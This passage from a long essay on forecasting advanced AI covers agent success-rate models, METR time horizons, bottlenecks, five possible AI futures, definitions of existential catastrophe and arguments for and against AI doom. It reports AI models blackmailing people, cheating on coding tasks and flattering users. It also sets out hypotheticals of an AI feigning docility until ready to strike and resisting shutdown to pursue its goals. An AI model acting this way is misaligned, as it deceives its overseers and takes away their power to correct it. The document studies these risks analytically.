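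These arguments rule out omniscience, but they don't show that most useful tasks have a ceiling near the human level. Heninger and Johnson themselves say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room above it. In the discussion under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the essay had merged the question of what no machine can do with the question of how far machines can surpass people. The reader's example was an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed, which couldn't predict next month's weather but would far exceed any human organisation.

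*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if unpredictable systems made successful planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. Chaos could stop a machine from greatly outdoing people only if humans had already found nearly all the regularities in the world that anyone can use. That is hard to believe if we also expect human science to keep advancing.

Some unpredictable systems can also be controlled. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright. Good pinball players, according to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, try to keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. Some of the LessWrong commenters pointed out that control usually needs continual intervention and gets much harder when other agents push back. These limits give some support to Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that unpredictable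 human behaviour would make precise, long-term manipulation difficult. Their suggestion is less reassuring about cruder manipulation, which people already manage without superhuman intelligence.

For many purposes, an agent only has to do better than its rivals. A general with a reliable nine-day weather forecast has an advantage over one with a five-day forecast, without needing to know the weather a month ahead. Low ceilings on skill matter most for AI forecasts that depend on a specific feat, such as predicting one person's decisions years ahead or designing a working drug without any trials.

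### How often the system succeeds

Skill includes reliability. A surgeon who operates well on half her patients and kills the rest is not a good surgeon. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes about half the time, so it doesn't show that the AI can do tasks of that length reliably.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

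S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

The horizon at success rate p is h · ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the horizon at 50%. METR measured h at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives horizons of 3.9 hours at 80%, about 10 minutes at 99% and one minute at 99.9%.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. If horizons double every four months, agents would take about 13 more months to reach the same task length with the extra nine.

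The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is sometimes much wider than Ord's formula predicts from a constant failure rate. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's statement on the model, which gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, both on METR's original task suite. The formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was the longest METR had published, but the 80% horizon was slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR explained that Opus 4.5 did comparatively well on longer tasks, which flattened its success curve. Noise may also have contributed. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon began at 1 hour 49 minutes, and a horizon that short would imply 35 minutes at 80%, fairly close to the measurement.

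The fitted curve can exaggerate the gap as well. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve slope too gently, and without them the gap shrank from about tenfold to about fourfold. In *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from how well AI models perform on them, the leading models had horizons of about 2 hours at 50% and 40 minutes at 80%, which is the one-third ratio Ord predicted.

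Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines break down or patients die:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets how risk changes during the task. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord changes his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and warns that horizons at 99% are probably shorter than the earlier formula implied. The difference is easy to calculate for a 12-hour horizon, using κ = 0.6, which Ord treats as typical of AI agents.

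| Success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon if it falls, with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

Assuming a falling rate is more optimistic for long tasks. It gives the same agent a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task, compared with 6% under the constant rate.

We can't tell from the data which curve to use, because Hamilton's Weibull curves and METR's logistic ones fit about equally well. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long with the Weibull curves. That difference matters because much useful work needs a success rate of at least 99%.

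It is also unclear whether the failure rate falls within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that a curve of success against task length can't answer this question. Suppose the failure rate is constant during every task, but some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents almost never succeed on the hard tasks once they get long, so most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Average success then declines slowly, as though agents became more reliable while they worked. METR's data contain such a mixture. Among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

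Zhao addresses this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. With a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. The curve for two successes should therefore match the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If the average failure rate falls during a task, the shift should be at least that large. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao finds a smaller shift, which suggests that the failure rate rises. This inference depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be only a loose measure of difficulty. Checking this would require testing the same task at several lengths.

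How much this matters depends on whether someone can easily check the result. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, a failed attempt does little harm, and seven independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 99.2% chance of at least one success. But retrying doesn't help with tasks the model always fails, or when the first mistake is irreversible.

### How broad the skill becomes

A system could become extremely good at programming and mathematics and still fall far short of superintelligence. So whether AI will keep gaining new kinds of skill is a separate question from how fast it will improve at the skills it already has.

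In the Philosophical Multicore essay *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), the blogger Michael Dickens criticises people who expect AI to improve only at what it already does. In 2021 AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic, and it wrote code in short snippets that a human had to check for errors. By August 2026 it was writing code on its own and settling old mathematical conjectures, mostly by finding counterexamples. Dickens concludes that the simplest extrapolation is that AI will learn to do things it is currently bad at. He doubts advice to leave programming for a manual trade, because he wouldn't be surprised if robots outperformed the best human electricians by 2029.

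He says he isn't strongly predicting that AI will gain new skills or in what order. But because AI is good at helping to develop better AI, he is much more confident that artificial general intelligence will arrive before long, unless progress reaches a natural limit or people deliberately stop it.

The history he describes is evidence against a fixed list of skills, and so are Erdil's examples of failed forecasts, discussed above. But a list of recently acquired skills leaves out the ones AI failed to acquire, so we can't use it to predict how quickly the remaining gaps will close. Programming and mathematics may also be special cases, because a program can often check the answer.

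Measurements outside software show that current ability is uneven. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its visual interface are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

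How long such gaps matter depends on how fast each skill improves. If horizons in two fields both double every four months, a field that is 100 times behind reaches any given length a little over two years later. METR found similar growth rates in several fields, which supports Dickens's view. But any skills that depend on data nobody has collected or robots nobody has built could stay far behind for much longer. Superintelligence requires nearly all cognitive skills, so its date depends more on the slow fields than on the fast ones. Robotics could lag without delaying superintelligence, which is defined by cognitive skills, but what a superintelligence could accomplish might then depend on people doing physical work for it.

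### What a score implies about power

Someone who forecasts an AI system's score still has to explain what a system with that score could do in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think we don't yet know enough to do this. On their book's website, they answer no to the question *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* They accept that a trend line that has been straight for years often stays straight for another year or two, but they say nobody knows which real-world abilities correspond to which height on the line.

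Yudkowsky and Soares use perplexity as an example. It measures how well a language model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point. Researchers can project perplexity years ahead, but they couldn't have worked out beforehand which value would correspond to a particular standard of chess. They had to build the models and have them play. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares say, nobody knows where on the graph an AI would gain the ability to kill everyone.

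Time horizons partly meet this objection, because an hour of a programmer's work is meaningful in a way that a perplexity score isn't. But as Nguyen and Fithian found, a tenfold longer horizon can be a large or a small gain in difficulty, depending on where it starts. METR also notes a case in which human effort seems to be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. On OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, which uses paid freelance programming jobs, a model's success rate didn't correlate with the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes.

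An unbounded score can also look more dramatic than the change behind it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task has n independent steps and each fails with probability ε. The chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n, and it falls to one half at about

n = 0.69/ε.

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, and the horizon grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. But in this model, a system with an infinite horizon has only learned to do ordinary steps without mistakes. That would be very valuable and might make huge projects possible, though it doesn't imply that the system could take any step humans couldn't.

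The objection from Yudkowsky and Soares also applies to reassuring forecasts, because without knowing which score goes with a dangerous ability, no one can say that a given score is safe. Researchers can still test certain dangerous abilities directly, such as breaking into computer networks, and compare the results with general scores as new models appear. But these comparisons become unreliable for systems more capable than the strongest model tested, which include any superintelligence.

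### Bottlenecks

Even a known ability may have a smaller effect than its size suggests, because most work has several parts. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the problem in 1967 for computers that split a calculation among many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in a project. If it does that part 10 times faster, the project runs 5.3 times faster, and if it does it 100 times faster, the project runs 9.2 times faster. Even if that part becomes instant, the remaining tenth takes as long as before, so the project can run at most 10 times faster. More skill at the automated part can't raise that limit, but automating 99% of the work raises it to 100 times, which is another reason the breadth of AI's skills matters.

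Software development offers a test because developers adopted AI early and each stage of their work leaves records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared their output. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

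| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple one-stage version of their model, with equal weights on code and human effort and the human effort held fixed, an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

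They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps had risen broadly since mid-2025, but their total usage in the first three months after launch had not. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data don't show which.

This evidence about bottlenecks is only suggestive. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so even careful matching can't rule out every other difference between adopters and the rest. The marketplaces leave out software that companies write for their own use, and downloads and ratings are indirect signs of quality. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, and some of the fall from 17.3 to 2.8 may be because AI writes longer code.

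*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The share of work AI performs can therefore be a bad guide to how much more work gets done. The study doesn't show the same narrowing of effects towards the finished product, because it measured code contributions, which come well before a release.

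These limits depend on how work is divided between people and AI. If AI becomes good enough to review code and manage releases, human effort at those stages will limit output less, and Demirer and colleagues say the future effect depends partly on this. Other limits would remain, such as the time users have to try new apps, however well AI writes them.

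## The range of outcomes, and what makes one good or bad

Ceilings and bottlenecks limit how much AI can change the world. To judge whether anyone would welcome the changes, a forecaster also needs a list of possible outcomes and a standard for comparing them.

### Five worlds

Aaronson and Barak modeled their 2023 essay on the work of the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that would follow from different answers to open questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently. We already live in one of Impagliazzo's worlds, though nobody can yet prove which. The AI worlds, by contrast, depend on laws and social choices as well as mathematics. They may mix, and humanity could move from one to another.

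Three questions sort them: does AI progress stall, does civilisation recognisably continue if it doesn't, and is the result good or bad?

| World | Does AI progress stall? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Yes | Limited effects, good and bad |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Good |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Bad |
| Singularia | No | No | Good |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Bad |

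In AI-Fizzle, AI still replaces some jobs and raises productivity. Aaronson and Barak compare AI in this scenario to nuclear power, which once seemed to have limitless potential and decades later has fulfilled little of it. Many people blame politics rather than engineering for that, so Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI could fizzle for political reasons too.

In Futurama, AI brings about a revolution as large as the industrial one, but no larger. AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but people still use it as a tool and hardly anyone thinks it is sentient. Most of the harm comes from careless or malicious users. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology leads people to lose jobs and privacy. They also lose a long-standing protection against oppression, because a government with obedient machines no longer needs human soldiers and officials, who can refuse or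 subvert orders.

In the Singularia and Paperclipalypse scenarios, AI stops being a tool. It no longer needs people to supply data, hardware or energy, it improves itself ever faster, and it pursues goals in the physical world. In Singularia, these systems act like benevolent gods toward people and give them unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out.

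The last name refers to a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. In the comments under the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the AI's goals need not be so simple. He uses "paperclips" to mean any set of goals, even thousands of them, whose best achievable outcome contains nothing that even the most broad-minded human would find wonderful.

Another commenter, Daniel Paleka, argued that the scheme makes the worlds look further apart than they are. The scheme groups possible futures by their results, then describes a typical one from each group. Two futures that differ in a single decision by one person could be in different groups. Aaronson and Barak's own description of Paperclipalypse supports him, because they say the AI might pretend to be a docile tool until it was ready to strike, in which case the world would look like Futurama until then.

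Paleka also thought the scheme gave people nothing to act on, which is too harsh, since Aaronson and Barak use it to discuss regulation. In AI-Fizzle, rules for AI matter little. In Futurama, governments should stop a few companies or states from gathering so much power that the world turns into AI-Dystopia. But Paleka is right about the other two worlds, because people can't follow the advice for them without knowing in advance which one is coming. Regulation would be unnecessary on the way to Singularia, while only the most draconian measures might prevent Paperclipalypse.

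Aaronson suggested to a reader that the worlds lie on a continuum, where an extreme Futurama would be Singularia and an extreme AI-Dystopia would be Paperclipalypse. The reader replied that the two bad worlds might feel alike to people without power but would need quite different remedies. Another reader noticed that some people worried about AI are trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, while others are trying to get Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse. This difference may explain why the two groups agree on so little.

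### Bad futures with weak AI, good futures with modest AI

AI-Fizzle assumes that weak AI has limited effects. A speculative story about the near future challenges that assumption. In it, a corporation buys an architecture firm, fires 99% of the architects and replaces them with a chatbot. A property developer uses it to design an apartment block. The chatbot accepts all his bad ideas, and the finished building overheats, grows mould and has no boiler room. But the design was so cheap that he still makes a larger profit than usual.

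Companies then do the same to other professions. As fewer experts remain to correct the machines' errors, planes crash and blackouts spread. Finally, a nuclear warning system built with AI mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a war that destroys civilisation.

The story's author considers this scenario very unlikely, partly because the public already distrusts technology companies and would probably demand regulation. But it requires much less capable AI than other stories of AI doom, and the AI's intentions don't matter, so a friendly, incompetent system would be enough. The danger comes from people overestimating AI, so better AI would not remove it if expectations rose faster than capability.

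Modest AI could also lead to a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), observed that today's world would simply be better without childhood leukaemia. AI could help with many improvements of that size without approaching superintelligence. Bostrom thinks humanity could in principle get most of the benefits of advanced AI by writing separate software for every task instead, though he expects it would be much easier to build one AI that learns them all.

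### What counts as a catastrophe

The catastrophes at issue here are far larger than a tsunami. Philosophers call them existential catastrophes, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several ways to define them.

The simplest definition is human extinction, which Greaves refines to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The definition includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. It refers to life that originated on Earth, rather than to humans, because it shouldn't matter if our descendants evolve into another species or move to another planet.

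This still leaves out events that could be about as bad. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level for the rest of its existence, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. If the value of a future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, extinction would eliminate nearly all of that value. The loss is less clear if an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, or if preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

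A broader definition covers any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But if "value" means how things actually turn out, nobody can classify an event with certainty until long afterwards. A dictatorship that seemed permanent wouldn't count if it collapsed after ten years. The definition would, however, include helping a stranger across the road if that led, through a series of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

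Greaves therefore favours a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Let V be the expected value of the future before an event C. Let V_C be its expected value given C, and V_X its expected value given immediate, painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α(V − V_X),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

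One of her examples is a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a free future 100 and a future under the dictatorship 5, and that V was 90 before the takeover. The expected value afterwards is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

The takeover has destroyed 93% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%. If rebels later overthrow the regime against the odds, Greaves would describe the history as a catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that at least roughly doubles the expected value of the future.

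The best-known definitions of existential catastrophe, by Bostrom and Toby Ord, refer to the destruction of humanity's potential. But if potential means the best future still possible, a dictatorship that humanity could still escape leaves it intact. Greaves concludes that potential should be understood as expected value.

Her definition also has to distinguish causing a loss from revealing one. Suppose the dictators have secretly made their rule impossible to overthrow. Expectations collapse when the public finds out, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictators took over. Greaves therefore calculates V_C from what C would cause, and leaves out what C would only reveal about past events.

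The formula doesn't require the loss to be permanent. It would cover a case in which a sadist created an astronomical number of people this century and tortured them all, even if life returned to normal after 2200. Greaves says we might exclude such cases by requiring permanence, since the realistic dangers all involve lasting losses. Most arguments about AI catastrophe assume that requirement, although nobody can directly observe that a loss is permanent.

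The formula also depends on what people expected beforehand. *Varieties of Doom* includes missing out on immortality and abundance among its kinds of doom. For someone who was almost certain of Singularia, AI-Fizzle would destroy most of the future's expected value, while for someone who expected little from AI, the loss would be small. Greaves offers a way to avoid calling this a catastrophe. Building the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never building one isn't naturally an event, and we could treat the failure to reach Singularia the same way.

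### What counts as a utopia

A utopia is a society in which life is about as good as it could be. A dystopia is a society that survives but in which most people live badly or without freedom. A dystopia can be an existential catastrophe if it is almost certain to last, but it need not be one if people can still reverse it. Abundance is a narrower idea than utopia, since people could share cheap goods and still lack other things that make life worth living.

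In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. They reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort, and they can alter human nature as they please. Bostrom calls this a solved world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, most earlier utopias were shallow by comparison because they still contained scarcity, sickness and death and only handled them better.

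In a review of the book *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains why a solved world raises harder questions than the end of paid work. People without jobs could still fill their lives with sport, art and study. But in a solved world, tiny machines could exercise their bodies while they slept and AI could write knowledge into their brains, so even exercise and study would lose their practical purpose.

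Not everyone would get what they wanted, either. Bostrom points out in the interview that two billionaires can't both own the largest yacht in the world, however rich they become. He also accepts that people might have to give up or rethink some of their values, including the sense of purpose that comes from being needed.

He is still optimistic. People could enjoy far more intense pleasure and appreciate beauty and truth more deeply. They could also create artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole by hand. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* says that a world in which AI is better even at parenting "may sound more dystopian than utopian".

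Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests great pleasure could make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a fully meaningful life has to produce something good, which people in a solved world could no longer do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough.

### Four disputed cases

*Plenty without human control.* Aaronson's *My Optimistic Vision for 2050* describes a single super-AI that meets everyone's material needs. It leaves people free to enjoy family, friendship, art and exploration, but not to harm one another or build another AI that could overthrow it. He admits that something would be lost, since nobody would need human scientists any more, but says he would accept this future "in a heartbeat" given the realistic alternatives.

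Whether he is right depends on whether self-government is valuable in itself. If it only helps people to live well, a reliably kind ruler makes it unnecessary, and the remaining worry is the factual one that nobody could correct the AI if it stopped being kind. For someone who values self-government for its own sake, losing it is bad even if the AI never makes a mistake. Greaves's totalitarian example doesn't settle the question, because most people in it have very low welfare. But she allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could also be a catastrophe.

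*Contented people managed by machines.* Here the AI also controls what people feel and want. A reader of Aaronson and Barak imagined that researchers might get AI to care about keeping people alive but not about the other things humans value, so it kept everyone in tiny cages and drugged them to be happy. This could be a utopia if pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well, but it is a dystopia if a good life also requires knowledge, achievement or real relationships.

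We couldn't settle this by asking the inhabitants, because the machines produced their contentment. In defence of pleasure, Bostrom suggests that people who look down on it might change their minds after sampling what advanced technology could offer. Perhaps they would, but a drug that simply made people approve of taking it would have the same effect.

*Human extinction followed by flourishing machines.* Isaac Grosof, another of Aaronson and Barak's readers, would call a future good if it contained beings with interesting and joyful lives, whether or not they were human. Greaves agrees that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by AI would not necessarily be a catastrophe if the AI is intelligent and sentient. Even machines that felt nothing could be acceptable successors if they created many other beings with good lives. People who think human survival matters for its own sake will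 reject this. Both sides could agree that the outcome was terrible if the machines felt nothing and created no beings that did.

How humanity disappeared would also matter to many people. Killing eight billion people would be a monstrous wrong even if the killers then flourished, whereas a population that gradually and willingly changed into something else might not think it had died out. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticises Bostrom for neglecting non-human beings, and predicts that people in a solved world would want to change and that most of its inhabitants would be new forms of life, including conscious machines.

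*Great gains for most and ruin for some.* Suppose AI makes 90% of people better off by 10 units of well-being each and the other 10% worse off by 50 units each. For every hundred people, the gains come to 900 units and the losses to 500. People who judge by the total will call this an improvement, but those who give strong priority to the worst off, or who think one person's gain can't make up for another's ruin, may call it a dystopia. Aaronson and Barak see the same disagreement about the present, with some people emphasising the billions whom technology has lifted out of poverty and others the inequality and suffering that remain. The dispute would disappear if the winners fully compensated the losers, but whether they do depends on politics rather than on what AI can do.

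### Forecasting questions about the five worlds

Two forecasting websites host questions about which of the five worlds will come about. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) collects probabilities from forecasters and is due to resolve on 1 January 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is a market in which people bet play money, and the price of each answer serves as its probability. In 2150, whoever is then moderating the site will resolve it according to their opinions.

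| World | Metaculus, 4 July 2025 | Manifold, 8 April 2025 | Manifold, 15 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 30% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 10% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 43% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 7% |

Metaculus had 230 forecasters on that date, and the Manifold market had 77 traders by December. The Manifold figures look much more optimistic, but the two questions resolve a century apart. Since humanity could move from one world to another, a forecaster could expect Futurama in 2050 and Singularia in 2150 without contradiction.

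According to the Manifold market's description, both dates are "too late for profit-seeking bets". If a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed payment of 100 units in 2150 would be worth about a quarter of a unit today. Hardly anyone will correct a wrong price for that reward. A trader can still profit by guessing which way the price will move next, but that is a bet on other traders' opinions, which may have little to do with the outcome in 2150.

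The outcome also affects who is left to judge it. If AI kills everyone, no moderators will be left to pay the people who bet on Paperclipalypse, so a trader who cared only about winning would never hold that answer until 2150. Its 7% price is therefore a poor estimate of the probability of extinction. On another Manifold market about the same five worlds, *Which AI future will we get?*, one user joked that AI-Dystopia would force the market to resolve as Singularia.

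The creator of that second market calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use its probabilities as a guide when resolving it, unless they seem mistaken or manipulated. This is circular, because the price is supposed to predict a result that partly depends on it. With few traders, the price also moves a lot. At 44, 51, 55 and 69 traders, the probability of Paperclipalypse was 22%, 16%, 9% and 30%, and that of AI-Fizzle was 5%, 20%, 0.7% and 6%. The 30% for Paperclipalypse is more than four times its probability in the moderators' market in December 2025.

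Even conscientious judges would have trouble classifying some futures. Users of the moderators' market asked what would happen if there were several godlike AIs and only some were benevolent, and whether AI-Fizzle would include a world war that stopped people from building superintelligence. A nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system would be just as hard to classify, because AI would have stalled, as in AI-Fizzle, but the effects would be closer to those of Paperclipalypse. In the four disputed cases above, the judges would have to decide what was good as well as what had happened, so a forecaster who predicted the events perfectly could still lose by misjudging what the moderators of 2150 would call good.

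## Arguments from high capability to an outcome

Aaronson and Barak describe five possible outcomes of AI without arguing that any is likely. Other writers argue for a particular outcome, whether catastrophe, abundance, a slow loss of human influence or manageable change. To compare their arguments, this section assumes that developers build AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work. None of the four outcomes follows from that assumption alone. Each argument needs further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those.

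### Catastrophe: goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known argument for catastrophe in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four main premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals off the numbers.
2. Training rewards behaviour, so a system may acquire goals that merely happened to produce the right behaviour during training. Once it has new options, those goals may lead it to act very differently.
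3. A superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.
4. Developers would have to get this right the first time, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares AI training to gardening. A gardener can supply water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares supported the second premise with an example from human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily. People with the same taste later invented Oreos and Doritos. The gap between what people enjoyed and what kept them alive was small until technology gave them new things to eat. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way.

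The third premise can hold even if the AI doesn't hate people, because power and resources help with almost any goal. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to stop people from interfering.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison with evolution. They founded Mechanize, whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They also argue that no observation could refute the theory, but their objections to its premises don't depend on that claim.

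Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is much closer than natural selection to how a brain learns, and that the results of learning are fairly predictable. For example, people who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it too.

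A reader commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that developers have little fine control over the goals a network develops. Developers can reach every connection, but they adjust them all with a simple formula for scoring the output and a standard rule for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA. In practice, the reader said, developers try a few scoring formulas and see what works.

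The objection weakens evolution as evidence, since gradient descent is a more direct method. But the lending example doesn't show that an AI's goals would survive a large increase in power. A child learns with a human brain and, as an adult, usually lives in a world much like the one where the lessons took place. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an unfamiliar kind of mind with options that never came up in training.

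Barnett and colleagues also dispute that AI goals are alien. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that have blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues point out that humans do all of these things, and that most chatbots rarely do. They argue that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should accept superintelligent AI with similar morals.

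Another forum reader thought this missed the danger, because a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could also be a disaster. The existence of vicious human dictators supports that reply. But the argument leads to catastrophe only if one person or system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, and many people who doubt the argument doubt that step.

### A single goal or a mixture of personalities

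Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a different criticism of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He describes the usual case for power-seeking as follows: developers train a model to pursue goals in many environments, gaining power helps in most of them, and so the model learns to seek power everywhere. Amodei thinks this reasoning tacitly assumes that the model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their initial training text, and that later training mostly selects among them.

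A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that single-mindedness is a carefully argued conclusion about superintelligence, not a hidden assumption. Both views could be right, since a conclusion about what a fully rational agent would do may not describe the systems companies train.

Amodei still takes the danger seriously and thinks a more moderate argument is stronger. He argues that models behave in strange ways, and that as they become more capable, some of that behaviour may become persistent and destructive. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where it has to defeat everyone else. He thinks misalignment, a mismatch between an AI's goals and what people want, has a real chance of causing disaster, but he denies that disaster is inevitable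 or even probable from first principles.

This version requires much less to be true than the one in the book, and it supports a weaker conclusion. It is a reason to spend heavily on prevention, but it doesn't justify being almost certain that everyone will die.

### Whether developers get only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into a time before it can kill everyone and a time after. Developers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second. In a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions beforehand, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something.

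Barnett and colleagues answer that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems. They see no sharp line between a powerless AI and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances but people can still correct them. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far more obedient as the company found and fixed problems.

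Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this when they compared AI to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues call the comparison worthless as evidence because dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help people tame them.

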